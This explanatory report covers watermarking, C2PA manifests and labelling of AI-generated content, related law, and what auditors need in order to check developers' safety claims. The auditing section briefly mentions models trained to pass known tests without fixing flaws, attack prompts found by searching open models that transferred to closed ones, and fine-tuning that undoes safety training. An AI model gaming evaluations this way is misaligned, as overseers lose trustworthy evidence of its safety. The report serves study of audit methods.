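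A variant uses the same green list throughout the text. It survives editing better, because changing one word no longer affects the green list for the next, but an attacker can work out the list more easily (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026, *Watermarks Without Verification*).

### How Google's SynthID marks text

The green-list method makes some words more likely than they would be under the model's original probabilities. SynthID-Text, which Google has used in its Gemini products since 2024, can avoid this by changing only the source of randomness used to pick each word.

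The model draws several candidates for the next word according to their normal probabilities. Software uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a number that looks random. It then runs a knockout tournament in which the candidate with the higher number advances. More rounds make the mark stronger. The detector checks a text by recalculating these numbers for the words in the text and averaging them.

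Suppose two candidates are each assigned a 0 or 1 with equal chance. If they are different words, the winner has a 0 only when both do, so it has a 1 three times out of four. The numbers average about 0.75 in marked text with many such choices, and about 0.5 in ordinary text. If both candidates are the same word, the tournament has no effect and that word adds no evidence that the text is marked.

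The key's numbers are effectively random, so each word is as likely to appear in a single answer as it would be without the watermark. But if many people ask the same question, a fixed key makes their answers more alike. SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that changes the probabilities, as the green-list method does.

Google has published the method in *Nature*, released the code, and made it available through a widely used Hugging Face software library. Outsiders can therefore test the method, but not the exact settings and keys used in Gemini.

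Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of the watermark on two small open models, each answering 500 ordinary questions. The watermark changed the quality of the prose no more than changing the random seed did. On 364 programming problems, one model's success rate was about the same with the watermark (61.8%) as without it (61.4%), while the other's fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with the watermark. This is good evidence that the watermark does little harm to prose, but weaker evidence that it does little harm to code.

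### What Anthropic and Mistral have made public

Anthropic adopted a version of the SynthID-Text watermark in August 2026. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the watermark to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players would notice no difference, but someone who knew where in pi the game started could later recognise the sequence of moves. Anthropic says the watermark contains nothing that identifies a user or conversation.

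As of September 2026, Anthropic had not published how strong the mark is, whether it switches off when the model has little choice of words, or how often the detector makes mistakes. Nemecek and colleagues also point out that outsiders can't verify the promise about users, because they couldn't tell if a company gave each customer a different key and traced a text by finding the key that matched. They found no evidence that Anthropic does this.

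Mistral has published much more about how its scheme works. Its *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from December 2026, explains that software adds a random-looking amount, generated from the key, to each candidate word's score and picks the word with the highest total. The formula leaves each word's chance of being chosen unchanged. To keep answers varied, the system secretly chooses one of several sets of keys for each request. Mistral has also published computer-checked proofs of the scheme's main mathematical guarantees.

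Mistral explains detection with coin tosses. Someone who knows the secret number behind a series of 12 simulated tosses can predict all of them. A fair coin would match all 12 predictions only once in 4,096 attempts, on average. Mistral's detector similarly calculates the probability that ordinary text would fit the key at least as closely as the text being checked.

Both companies also attach C2PA manifests to supported files. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* describes the two marks as independent, so one may survive if the other fails.

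### Short text, edits and code

A detection rate means little without the false-positive rate, the share of unmarked texts the detector wrongly flags, because a stricter threshold lowers both.

OpenAI has its own scheme, textGrain, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports textGrain's error rates, which the table compares with the results for the other schemes. In English, 200 tokens is about 150 words.

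| Scheme | Length of text | False-positive target | Marked texts detected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, public version | 200 tokens | 1% | 39% | Nemecek and colleagues |
| SynthID-Text, public version | 400 tokens | 1% | 56–59% | Nemecek and colleagues |
| OpenAI's textGrain | 200 tokens | 1% | About 80% | Rijo |
| Mistral's scheme | 256 tokens | 0.1% | 91–95% | Mistral |

Mistral's results look best, especially since its false-positive target is ten times stricter. But Mistral tested its own scheme, and the three sources used different models and texts. Nemecek and colleagues also used a basic detector and the gentler setting of SynthID-Text, so Google's and Anthropic's own detectors may do better. The Decoder reports Google DeepMind's claim that the method can work on as few as three sentences. That may be true of unusually favourable passages, but the detection rate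 at 200 tokens suggests that most three-sentence passages would go undetected.

Even a low false-positive rate can cause many false accusations when marked text is rare. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays and AI wrote 100 of them. A detector with textGrain's error rates would catch about 80 of the 100 but would also flag 99 of the other 9,900, so more than half of the accused students would be innocent.

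When someone changes a quarter of the words, textGrain's detection rate falls to 17%. The drop is so steep partly because these schemes depend on context. If a scheme uses the four preceding words, for example, the detector needs all five words to be intact. Changing a quarter of the words at random would leave only 0.75^5, or 24%, of five-word sequences intact.

Translation removes the mark too. But a translation by Claude carries Claude's mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose all the words. The mark shows that a model was involved, but it doesn't establish who the author is.

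Documents that mix human and AI writing cause another problem. Mistral warns that its detector may flag a whole document when AI wrote only part of it. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark from Meta that is designed to locate the marked passages.

Watermarks are even harder to detect in code than in edited prose. Nemecek and colleagues measured how often a detector would score a watermarked sample higher than an unmarked one. The rate was 55% for code from one model and 57% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical with and without the watermark, so no detector could have told them apart. Most samples were also short, which left the detector little code to analyze.

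Anthropic acknowledges that code carries less of the mark, although comments allow more choice of wording. Mistral doesn't mark source code at all, according to *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (Cornelißen, 2026).

### Fingerprints and detectors that need no mark

C2PA uses "fingerprint" for a description that stays almost the same when a picture changes slightly, though engineers sometimes use the word for a hash. In one simple method, software shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid in shades of grey, then makes a 64-digit fingerprint by writing a 1 for each square brighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one. Compressing the picture might change three digits, while the fingerprints of two unrelated pictures might differ in about half.

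A company can store the fingerprints of its pictures and search for close matches later. This doesn't require changing the pictures, so it also works for old photographs. But it finds only pictures that are already in the database, and it may mistake two photos taken a second apart for copies of the same one. C2PA therefore recommends that a person review the matches.

Other detectors look for signs of AI in the content itself, so they need neither a mark nor a database. For text, a developer can train a classifier on examples written by people and by machines, or measure the probability that a language model assigns to each word. Anthropic gives examples of phrasing that such tools might detect, including AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly".

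These detectors can check text from any model, including models whose developers don't cooperate. Their accuracy depends on how different AI writing is from human writing, which can change with each new model. OpenAI withdrew its own text classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy. Research has found that these detectors more often wrongly flag text by non-native English writers as AI-generated, because a limited vocabulary is easier to predict. This finding doesn't apply directly to watermark detectors, which don't judge style, but they may still work better in some languages than others.

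### How a watermark can recover a lost manifest

Each method has a different weakness, so developers combine them. A manifest contains detailed information, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. An image watermark can survive a screenshot but has room for very little data. C2PA therefore uses the watermark as a reference number for a stored copy of the manifest.

When the newspaper publishes its flood photo, the software hides an identifier in the pixels as a watermark, notes this in the manifest and saves a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If a reader then posts a screenshot, it has no manifest, but a checker can extract the identifier and use it to retrieve the manifest from the repository. If the watermark is missing too, the checker can search by fingerprint instead.

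The recovered manifest describes the original file, so its hash won't match the screenshot. The checker can confirm that the manifest is genuine, but someone still has to compare the screenshot with the original or its thumbnail, because a forger could have added a second boat without destroying the watermark. There is also no central repository of manifests, so the checker has to know where to look.

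This method wouldn't work with the published version of SynthID-Text, which carries no identifier. Its detector gives only a score for the whole text. Other schemes can hide a short message in text, such as an account number, but that would make users traceable.

Suppose the hospital's AI tool writes a patient's letter with a watermarked model and saves it as a signed PDF. If the hospital prints the letter, the manifest is lost but the pattern in the words survives. Someone with access to the detector could scan the page and might find that the model was involved, but they couldn't find out which hospital sent the letter. A letter of 100 words might also be too short for the detector to give a result.

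### The methods compared

| Method | What a positive result shows | What breaks it | Who can check | Error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | Who signed the file, what they stated, and that the file is unchanged since | Screenshots, re-saving or any software that strips it | Anyone with free software | Almost no chance errors, but the statements may be false |
| Image watermark | A certain AI system probably made or edited the image | Heavy editing, or an attack designed to remove it | Depends on the developer; OpenAI has a public tool | Vary with the system and the type of editing |
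| Text watermark | A certain developer's model was probably involved | Rewriting, translation, short text, code | Anyone for Mistral; approved organisations for Anthropic | 39–95% detected at 200–256 tokens, with 0.1–1% false positives |
| Fingerprint database | The content closely matches a known item | Large changes, or an item missing from the database | Anyone the database's owner allows | Depend on how close a match must be |
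| Detector that needs no mark | The content resembles AI output | Paraphrasing, a different style, new models | Anyone with access to the tool | Vary with the model and writer; no standard test |

A negative result from any of these methods is weak evidence that a person made the content. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists several reasons why Claude's output may have no detectable mark, including heavy editing and the use of an older model.

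A public detector lets a journalist or patient check a text without asking permission, but an attacker can also use it to test small edits until it no longer detects the watermark. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations", and the company is giving researchers access first. Each company's detector recognises only that company's watermarks, so a reader who doesn't know which model wrote a text may have to try several detectors.

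### Forged marks

A forger may want to add a watermark rather than remove one, for example to make a genuine document look AI-written. *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking* (Aremu, Hussein and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that do this without the secret key.

With the green-list method, a forger could collect thousands of marked texts and count which words follow "the" more often than usual. Those words are probably green after "the". By repeating this for other common words, the forger could learn enough of the pattern to write a text that the detector would flag. Aremu and colleagues propose using several keys, which should make forgery harder because the collected texts would mix several patterns.

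An easier way to mislead people is to make a small edit to AI-generated text. Suppose a model writes a hospital letter telling a patient to take one tablet a day, and someone changes "one" to "ten". The watermark would survive, so a detector would still link the letter to the model, although the model never gave that advice. The C2PA signature on the PDF would fail because the file had changed, so the more fragile method is more useful in this case.

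Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) conclude that current text watermarks offer limited protection against false attribution. They propose a scheme in which nobody can make the detector flag a text that differs greatly from everything the model wrote. The detector would also identify the source of a flagged text, so an investigator could compare the hospital's letter with what the model wrote.

Forging a C2PA manifest is difficult without a signer's secret key, but someone who stole the key could sign anything until the authority revoked the certificate. C2PA therefore assesses how well each product protects its key, and the certificate records the security level. An attacker may find it easier to photograph a screen, or to remove the manifest and hope nobody expects one.

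### Open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can generate content without any of these marks. The text watermarks described here are added by the software that chooses each word, not by the model's weights, so a user can switch that software off or replace it. They can also delete the code that adds watermarks to images or manifests to files. People who want to deceive others can therefore avoid the marks easily.

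Organisations can mark their own output, but doing so takes more work. Customers who host Mistral's models themselves have to choose their own secret values and sign files with their own certificates. They also have to keep their old keys to recognise text they marked earlier. Other people can't detect the marks unless the organisation shares its keys or offers a detector.

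## Are AI-generated files marked in practice, and do the marks help people?

Most large Western AI developers now mark at least some of what their models produce, as European law requires. But in tests, social media platforms often removed the marks or failed to tell users about them. In experiments, an "AI-generated" label made people slightly more doubtful of both true and false posts.

### Who must mark and who must label

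Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as AI-made. Deployers must add a label that people can see or hear, but only to deepfakes and some text. The European Commission describes deepfakes as images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. Text needs a label if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns that a grammar check doesn't count as a review, and that a company may have trouble relying on a review it never documented.

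Under these rules, the vendor must add a machine-readable mark to the letter from the hospital's AI tool. The hospital doesn't have to label the letter, because it is neither a deepfake nor published for the public. The letter could therefore comply with Article 50 without showing the patient any sign that AI wrote it.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Six independent experts wrote it with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Companies that sign can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, while others must show national authorities that their own methods are good enough.

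The code calls for two layers of marking, because no single technique meets the legal standard for images, audio, video or text inside a file such as a PDF. The first layer is signed and time-stamped metadata, and the second is a hidden watermark. The code doesn't specify a metadata format, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says only C2PA fits the description. Fingerprints and logs of past output are optional, and the law firm PLMJ notes that they aren't sufficient on their own.

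Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks. This is usually free, though smaller companies may charge if their detector is expensive to run, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). The code makes detectors that work without a mark optional, on the grounds that they are too immature. As far as is technically feasible, marks should survive both ordinary handling, such as screenshots, and deliberate attempts to remove them. Deployers agree to use the Commission's AI icon or an equivalent label, or a spoken disclaimer where a visible label is impossible.

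The European Commission (2026) reports that 266 organisations had signed by 18 November 2026. Of these, 103 signed the providers' section and 219 signed the deployers' section, so 56 signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed as providers, and the deployers include Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania. The list doesn't include Midjourney, a popular image generator, or xAI, whose Grok model produced the sexualised images described earlier. Both companies must still obey Article 50 if they offer their systems in the EU.

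The code asks much less of social media platforms. It encourages them to preserve the metadata in uploaded files but doesn't require them to. Slaughter and May points out that it is unclear which company in the chain would be liable if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it. Google, Meta and Microsoft own YouTube, Instagram and LinkedIn, so they could fulfil all their commitments as developers while their platforms discard other companies' marks.

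### China and California

China's rules are broader than the EU's. Since September 2025, all AI-generated text, audio, images and video in China must carry both an explicit label and hidden metadata, according to Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. The rules penalise both removing a label and labelling human-made content as AI-generated. The second penalty is useful because a false label could discredit a genuine video.

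California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio. Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025) reports that lawmakers postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026. The act applies to AI providers with more than 1 million monthly users and, from 2027, to platforms with more than 2 million, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California AI Transparency Act including authorisation requirements enters into force*. It will extend to makers of cameras and other recording devices in 2028.

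| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems | September 2025 | 2 August 2026 |
| Content | Audio, images, video, text | Audio, images, video, text | Audio, images, video |
| AI developers | Must mark output for machines to read | Must add hidden metadata and an explicit label | Must offer a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a file |
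| Visible labels | Deepfakes, and unreviewed text on matters of public interest | All AI-generated content | Provisions on "clear, conspicuous" disclosures |
| Platforms | Code encourages them to preserve metadata | Rules also cover platforms' labelling | From 1 January 2027, must detect provenance data, show it and let users inspect it |

California's duty on platforms could matter more than anything in the European code, because it applies at the stage where most marks seem to disappear. The duty covers only provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, so a platform might not have to look for each developer's private watermark.

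### What developers have done

Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide, including text generated through its API or through cloud companies such as Amazon. It has also added watermarks to models released before the law applied. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control how varied the answers are. Claude attaches C2PA manifests only when it creates or processes a supported type of file, so a company that pastes Claude's text into its own PDF has to sign the PDF itself.

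Mistral launched its marking on 2 December 2026, the deadline for older systems. Marking is always on in Vibe, Mistral's own app, even for other companies' models. In the API and in Studio, where customers build their own products, it is off unless the customer turns it on. Mistral says this is because some customers may prefer their own marking system.

The European rules allow both approaches. Article 50 applies to whoever provides the finished AI system, and the code only encourages the developer of the underlying model to help. An early draft of the code would have bound model developers that signed it, but the final version doesn't.

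If the hospital's vendor built its letter-writing function on Claude, the text would carry a watermark even if nobody at the vendor had heard of Article 50. If it used Mistral's API, someone would have to know about the watermark option and turn it on. If nobody did, and the vendor marked the letters in no other way, it would be breaking the law, but the patient would be unlikely to find out.

Default settings can greatly affect how much of a developer's output is marked. Suppose half the output comes from the developer's own app and half from customers' products. If the developer marks everything, coverage is 100%. If it marks its own app's output but lets customers choose, and the customers who turn marking on produce a fifth of the customer half, coverage is 50% + (0.2 × 50%), or 60%. Some of the remaining 40% may carry customers' own marks.

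Other developers also mark their output unevenly. OpenAI introduced its text watermark for users in the EU. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found before the European rules applied that Meta did not seem to be adding C2PA manifests to images and videos from its meta.ai site, although Meta helps run the coalition behind the standard.

### What happens when people share the files

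Journalists have run three useful tests of the platforms. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes the simplest, which followed a single video from OpenAI's Sora app. Indicator ran two larger audits and gives the results of the first in its report on 516 posts.

| Test | What the testers posted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | All eight removed the manifest; only YouTube showed a notice |
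| Indicator, autumn 2025 | 516 posts of AI images and videos on five platforms | Platforms labelled 169 (33%); Pinterest did best, with 55% |
| Indicator, 2026 | More than 200 AI images and videos on the same five platforms | LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 15 of 105 images (14%) |

YouTube's notice in the Washington Post test was easy to miss because it appeared in the video's description, which viewers had to click to open. The notice said "Altered or synthetic content" and did not mention AI.

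One video is a very small sample, but the test shows what each platform's default settings did to a file known to have a manifest. Indicator's audits are better evidence of how often users see a label. In the first audit, Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, while TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool. By the second audit, every platform except Instagram had improved, though results still varied by platform, AI tool and upload device.

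The Post tested whether the manifest was still in the file, while Indicator counted visible labels. A platform can read a manifest, show a label and then delete the manifest, so users learn that AI was involved but can't check the details. Platforms can also read a manifest without showing a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, which helped create C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

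Marks can also disappear before a file reaches a platform. While preparing a guide to AI labels, Indicator found that saving an AI video to a laptop and uploading it elsewhere removed the metadata that many services rely on, as did cropping. A person could therefore remove the mark without meaning to deceive anyone.

All three tests took place before the European and Californian rules applied, so they can't show whether those rules have helped. Repeating the tests in early 2027 would be more informative, because California's duty on platforms will have begun. Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell, told Indicator that such audits need to be regular, since the features companies launch don't necessarily work.

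### What a missing mark means

Suppose that developers mark 60% of AI images and that 30% of those marks survive sharing. Then 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, of AI images reach viewers with a mark.

Suppose a person sees 1,000 images, half of them made by AI. Of the 500 AI images, 90 have a mark and 410 don't. None of the 500 camera photographs has one. That leaves 910 unmarked images, of which 410 are AI-made. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that an image is AI-made only slightly, from 50% to 45%.

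| AI images marked at source | Marks that survive sharing | AI images that arrive marked | Chance that an unmarked image is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 45% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 29% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 9% |

With these starting figures, preserving every existing mark would help far more than persuading every developer to add one. People can't safely treat an unmarked image as a photograph until nearly all developers add marks and nearly all marks are preserved.

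The figures are invented, and the answer also depends on how common AI images are. If they made up a tenth of what the person saw, an unmarked image would have about an 8% chance of being AI-made. For text, the share may be well above half. *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* (Uko, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis of about 900,000 new web pages, which found that roughly three-quarters contained some machine-written text, though this doesn't mean AI wrote three-quarters of the words.

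The calculation also assumes that harmful images are as likely to carry marks as harmless ones. They are probably less likely to, because people who want to deceive will try to avoid the marks. Even if 18% of images are marked on average, most of those could be harmless.

### How labels change belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two of the largest experiments on labels for AI images, with 7,579 Americans in total. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI image that fact-checkers had found misleading. Some saw no label, while others saw one of several warnings. Participants then said how likely they were to share the post and, after an unrelated task, how much they believed it.

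In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. The label "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. In the second experiment, a label stating that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The plain AI labels had little effect on people's stated willingness to share or otherwise engage with the post. People may share a post they don't believe, for example because it is funny.

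Those experiments used only misleading images, so they couldn't show how labels affect honest posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) included honest posts in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, a study of 1,354 participants in the US and the EU. Each person judged 24 posts that paired true or false claims with AI images or real photographs. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw correct labels and a third saw some wrong ones.

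Labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, raising the rate from 82.1% to 84.9%. But participants who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with real photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. They seem to have treated the label as evidence about whether the claim was true, although it only described the image.

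About 76% of participants still wanted the labels on real platforms, and 13.5% were against them. Two-thirds of the group whose labels were all correct thought they had noticed unlabeled AI images, so people might find it hard to trust even a perfect system.

Labelling only some AI images can also make unlabelled images more believable. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, half of them with AI images, and asked whether the events had happened. In the two groups that saw labels, three of the six AI images had one. On a 0–100 scale, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief in those images by about 9 points, and seeing labels raised belief in the unlabelled images by about 2 points. A "Misleading" label worked no better than "AI-generated", whereas stronger warnings did work better in the American study.

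The two-point rise for unlabeled images matters because it applies to many more images. Suppose platforms label 18 out of every 100 AI images. If the German results held, belief would fall by about 9 points for each of those 18 and rise by about 2 points for each of the other 82. The total fall of 162 points and the total rise of 164 would nearly cancel, so the labels would not reduce average belief in AI images.

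This is probably too pessimistic. Labels were more common in the experiment than they would be at 18% coverage, and rarer labels may have a weaker side effect. The increase was also only about 1 point for unlabelled AI images, which could be due to chance. It was 2.4 points for real photographs, where more trust may be a benefit. But even a 1-point increase would cancel about half of the labels' effect.

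*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* supports both findings with a much larger sample of 11,044 people in two experiments on political news posts. Labels made participants less willing to believe and share posts even when the claims were true, and partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. Three research teams have now found some version of this side effect for images, so it is probably real, though its size on a busy social media feed is unknown.

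The results for text are less consistent. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a nationally representative British sample, found that a label made text seem less accurate but had few wider effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The arguments were about equally persuasive whether they were labeled as written by an AI model, labeled as written by a human expert, or not labeled. These findings are compatible because a reader can doubt a text's accuracy and still find its argument convincing.

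In a smaller study, with just over 400 participants, an AI label made correct science posts seem less credible and false ones more credible, according to The Debrief. The second result conflicts with the image experiments, and basing policy on it would be unwise before someone repeats the study.

Most of these experiments were online surveys in which people judged posts. Participants probably paid more attention than they would while scrolling on a phone, where many people might not notice a small label. The experiments also measured immediate reactions, which could change as AI images become more ordinary.

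### Names hidden in files

Human rights groups worry that provenance records could expose the people who make content. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, describes a report by WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights. The report includes a hypothetical example of a documentary filmmaker whose editing software asks for her name during installation and, by default, adds her account details to the C2PA manifest of every file she exports. She films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file still contains her name.

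The software has a setting to prevent this, but it is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Removing her name from one file might not be enough. WITNESS warns that someone could combine the times, places and device identifiers in many files to trace a photographer's movements over months. A government could also require journalists to register their identity before publishing, without any change to the C2PA standard.

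The European code partly answers this objection. According to PLMJ, the code recommends adding further metadata only if it contains no personal or commercial data. Metadata can state that AI made a picture without naming the person who asked for it. But the code can't stop a camera or editing program from adding a name for other reasons, or a government outside the EU from demanding one.

WITNESS generally supports AI transparency rules and took part in work on the European code, so its report is a case for designing provenance records better rather than abandoning them. The simplest improvement would be for tools to leave identity out unless the user chooses to add it, and to show what a file contains before export. Platforms that strip manifests currently protect people to some extent by accident, but this wouldn't help the filmmaker, who sent her file directly. Once California requires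 platforms to show provenance data, safe default settings will matter more.

### People who use AI for help with writing

A watermark can appear in text that a person mostly wrote. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that drafts a press release and asks Claude to tidy or translate it. Masnick is more concerned about people who write in a second language and disabled people who rely on AI to communicate. A mark that shows only that AI was involved puts them in the same category as someone who used AI to write a fake news story.

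One reply is that readers can't see the mark, and the law doesn't require a visible label on most of this text. This should protect an employee whose emails nobody checks. Students are less protected, because educational organisations can apply to use Anthropic's detector and anyone can use Mistral's. A university could mistake a student's grammar corrections for cheating.

The label experiments suggest this concern is justified. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research in which people trusted headlines less when they were labelled as AI-generated, partly because they assumed AI had written the whole text. A more specific label, such as "translated with AI", might avoid that assumption, but a text watermark can't show whether AI translated the text or wrote it. The author would have to explain how they used AI, and a sceptical reader might not believe them.

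Explaining the use of AI doesn't always restore trust in a publisher. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study of AI-generated news images in which people responded better when the publisher said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it had done so to save money. Even with an explanation, they trusted the publisher less than if it had used photographs.

### Marks that only machines can read

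Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said when the code came out that Europeans "have a right to know" whether AI made or altered what they see. To learn this from a hidden mark, a person has to suspect the content, find the right company's detector and have permission to use it. The patient who doubts her hospital letter would not normally qualify for Anthropic's text detector, though she could use the company's free checker if she had a file with one of its manifests.

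Supporters can reply that the marks are meant to be read by software. A platform can check millions of uploads a day and show its users a simple label, whereas someone can crop out a visible mark in seconds. People would also soon ignore a visible notice on every AI-assisted email, as they do cookie banners. This is a good argument for machine-readable marks, but it depends on platforms passing the information on to users, which the European code doesn't require.

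### Certifying real photographs instead

Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that platforms should also explore ways to certify authentic content. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice on some videos whose C2PA data supports it. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite fact-checking research in which adding "Verified" labels to true stories stopped people from giving unlabelled stories extra credibility. They suggest a "Human-made" label might do the same for images.

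Certification has an important advantage over AI labels because the people who use it want to preserve it. A news photographer will keep the original file with the camera's signature intact, whereas someone spreading a fake wants to remove its AI mark and usually can. Faking a camera's signature is also harder than removing an AI mark.

But very few images would have a certificate at first. If cameras signed 20% of the real photographs in the earlier example of 1,000 images, half of them AI-made, and 30% of those signatures survived sharing, only 30 images would arrive with a certificate. Of the other 970, 500 would be AI-made, or about 52%, so a missing certificate would be almost no evidence that an image was AI-made. The 30 certified photographs would be much more trustworthy, which could be very useful to a newspaper choosing pictures of a flood.

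| | Labelling AI content | Certifying photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Who wants the mark to survive | Honest users of AI, at most | The photographer and publisher |
| What a genuine mark shows | AI was involved | A camera recorded the image |
| What no mark shows | Little, unless coverage is nearly complete | Little, unless coverage is nearly complete |
| Main risk | People believe unlabelled fakes | People dismiss uncertified real images |

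The two approaches can use the same C2PA system, and both fail if platforms strip the manifest. Certification would also create problems if people came to expect it. Arosha Bandara, who studies AI labels at Britain's Open University, told the Washington Post of a possible "dystopia" in which people mistrust every photo and video until someone authenticates it. Someone who films police violence on an old phone, or who has good reason to hide their identity, might then have the only footage of the event but no certificate.

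## What do auditors need that published records leave out?

An auditor has to check whether the findings a developer reports in a system card are true. This takes evidence that developers rarely publish, such as raw results, internal records and the exact model version they tested. The developers of the most capable models still mostly decide who sees this evidence.

### Testing a single claim

Suppose a system card states that a model gave harmful answers to 0.5% of harmful requests. A reader can compare this with the previous model's figure, or notice that the card omits the number of requests. An auditor would try to reproduce the figure, which requires at least six things.

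| What the auditor needs | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | The developer may have tested an earlier version than the one it released |
| Prompts | A model can refuse a blunt request more easily than one disguised as fiction |
| Scoring rules | A warning followed by partial instructions could count as harmful or safe |
| Raw results | The auditor can mark the answers again |
| Safeguards in force | Filters may have blocked answers that the model would otherwise have given |
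| Staff to question | They may be the only people who know which other tests the company ran |

Suppose the developer used 2,000 requests, and its grading software marked 10 answers as harmful. The auditor reads a random 200 of the other 1,990 answers and finds that four of them are harmful too. At that rate the software missed about 40, so the true figure is about 50 in 2,000, or 2.5%. The estimate is rough because it rests on four cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 5.5%, but even the low end is about twice the published 0.5%.

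A correct failure rate for single attempts can also mislead readers about the risk from repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who tries 20 times has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one. An auditor who can design new tests could measure the effect of repeated attempts, but one who is only allowed to repeat the developer's test could not.

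Better-written model cards could fully describe the test conditions, but they wouldn't show whether a company had softened or withheld bad results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking this requires independent access to information the company hasn't published.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access: black-box, grey-box, white-box and outside-the-box. An auditor can have outside-the-box access, which covers information about how a system was developed and deployed, together with any of the others.

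| Access | What the auditor can do or see | Use in checking the 0.5% claim |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the answers | Repeat the test and try new prompts |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Find refusals that were nearly harmful answers |
| White-box | Examine and modify the whole model | Search systematically for prompts that cause failures |
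| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data, documentation and internal test results | Find out what the developer tested and what it skipped |

A model card is a weak form of outside-the-box access, since it contains only a high-level description.

Auditors with only black-box access can't try every possible prompt, so they have to guess which ones will cause trouble, and they tend to miss rare failures. They also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it, which would matter if someone stole the model and ran it without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

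With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the answer, and use this to search for effective attacks. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were prompts that came from such searches on an open model and also worked on these closed ones. An auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether suppressed abilities return. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

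White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. White-box access would also let the auditor check whether the model's internal activity differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier could distinguish the two groups from that activity, that would be stronger evidence than any number of conversations without pandering. But methods for interpreting a model's internal activity are imperfect, according to the paper.

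*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum for an audit. Such access shows how the system would behave in practice, works for any type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The two papers are compatible, because the right level of access depends on the claim being checked. The hospital could learn most of what it needs about its triage tool by running past patients' notes through it. An auditor checking a claim that a model has no hidden ability to help with a weapon would need much deeper access.

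Brundage and colleagues reviewed outside testing in December 2025 and found that most evaluators had no more access than ordinary users. Some government institutes had seen internal documents or models' written reasoning, but grey-box and white-box access remained very limited.

### What different audits can conclude

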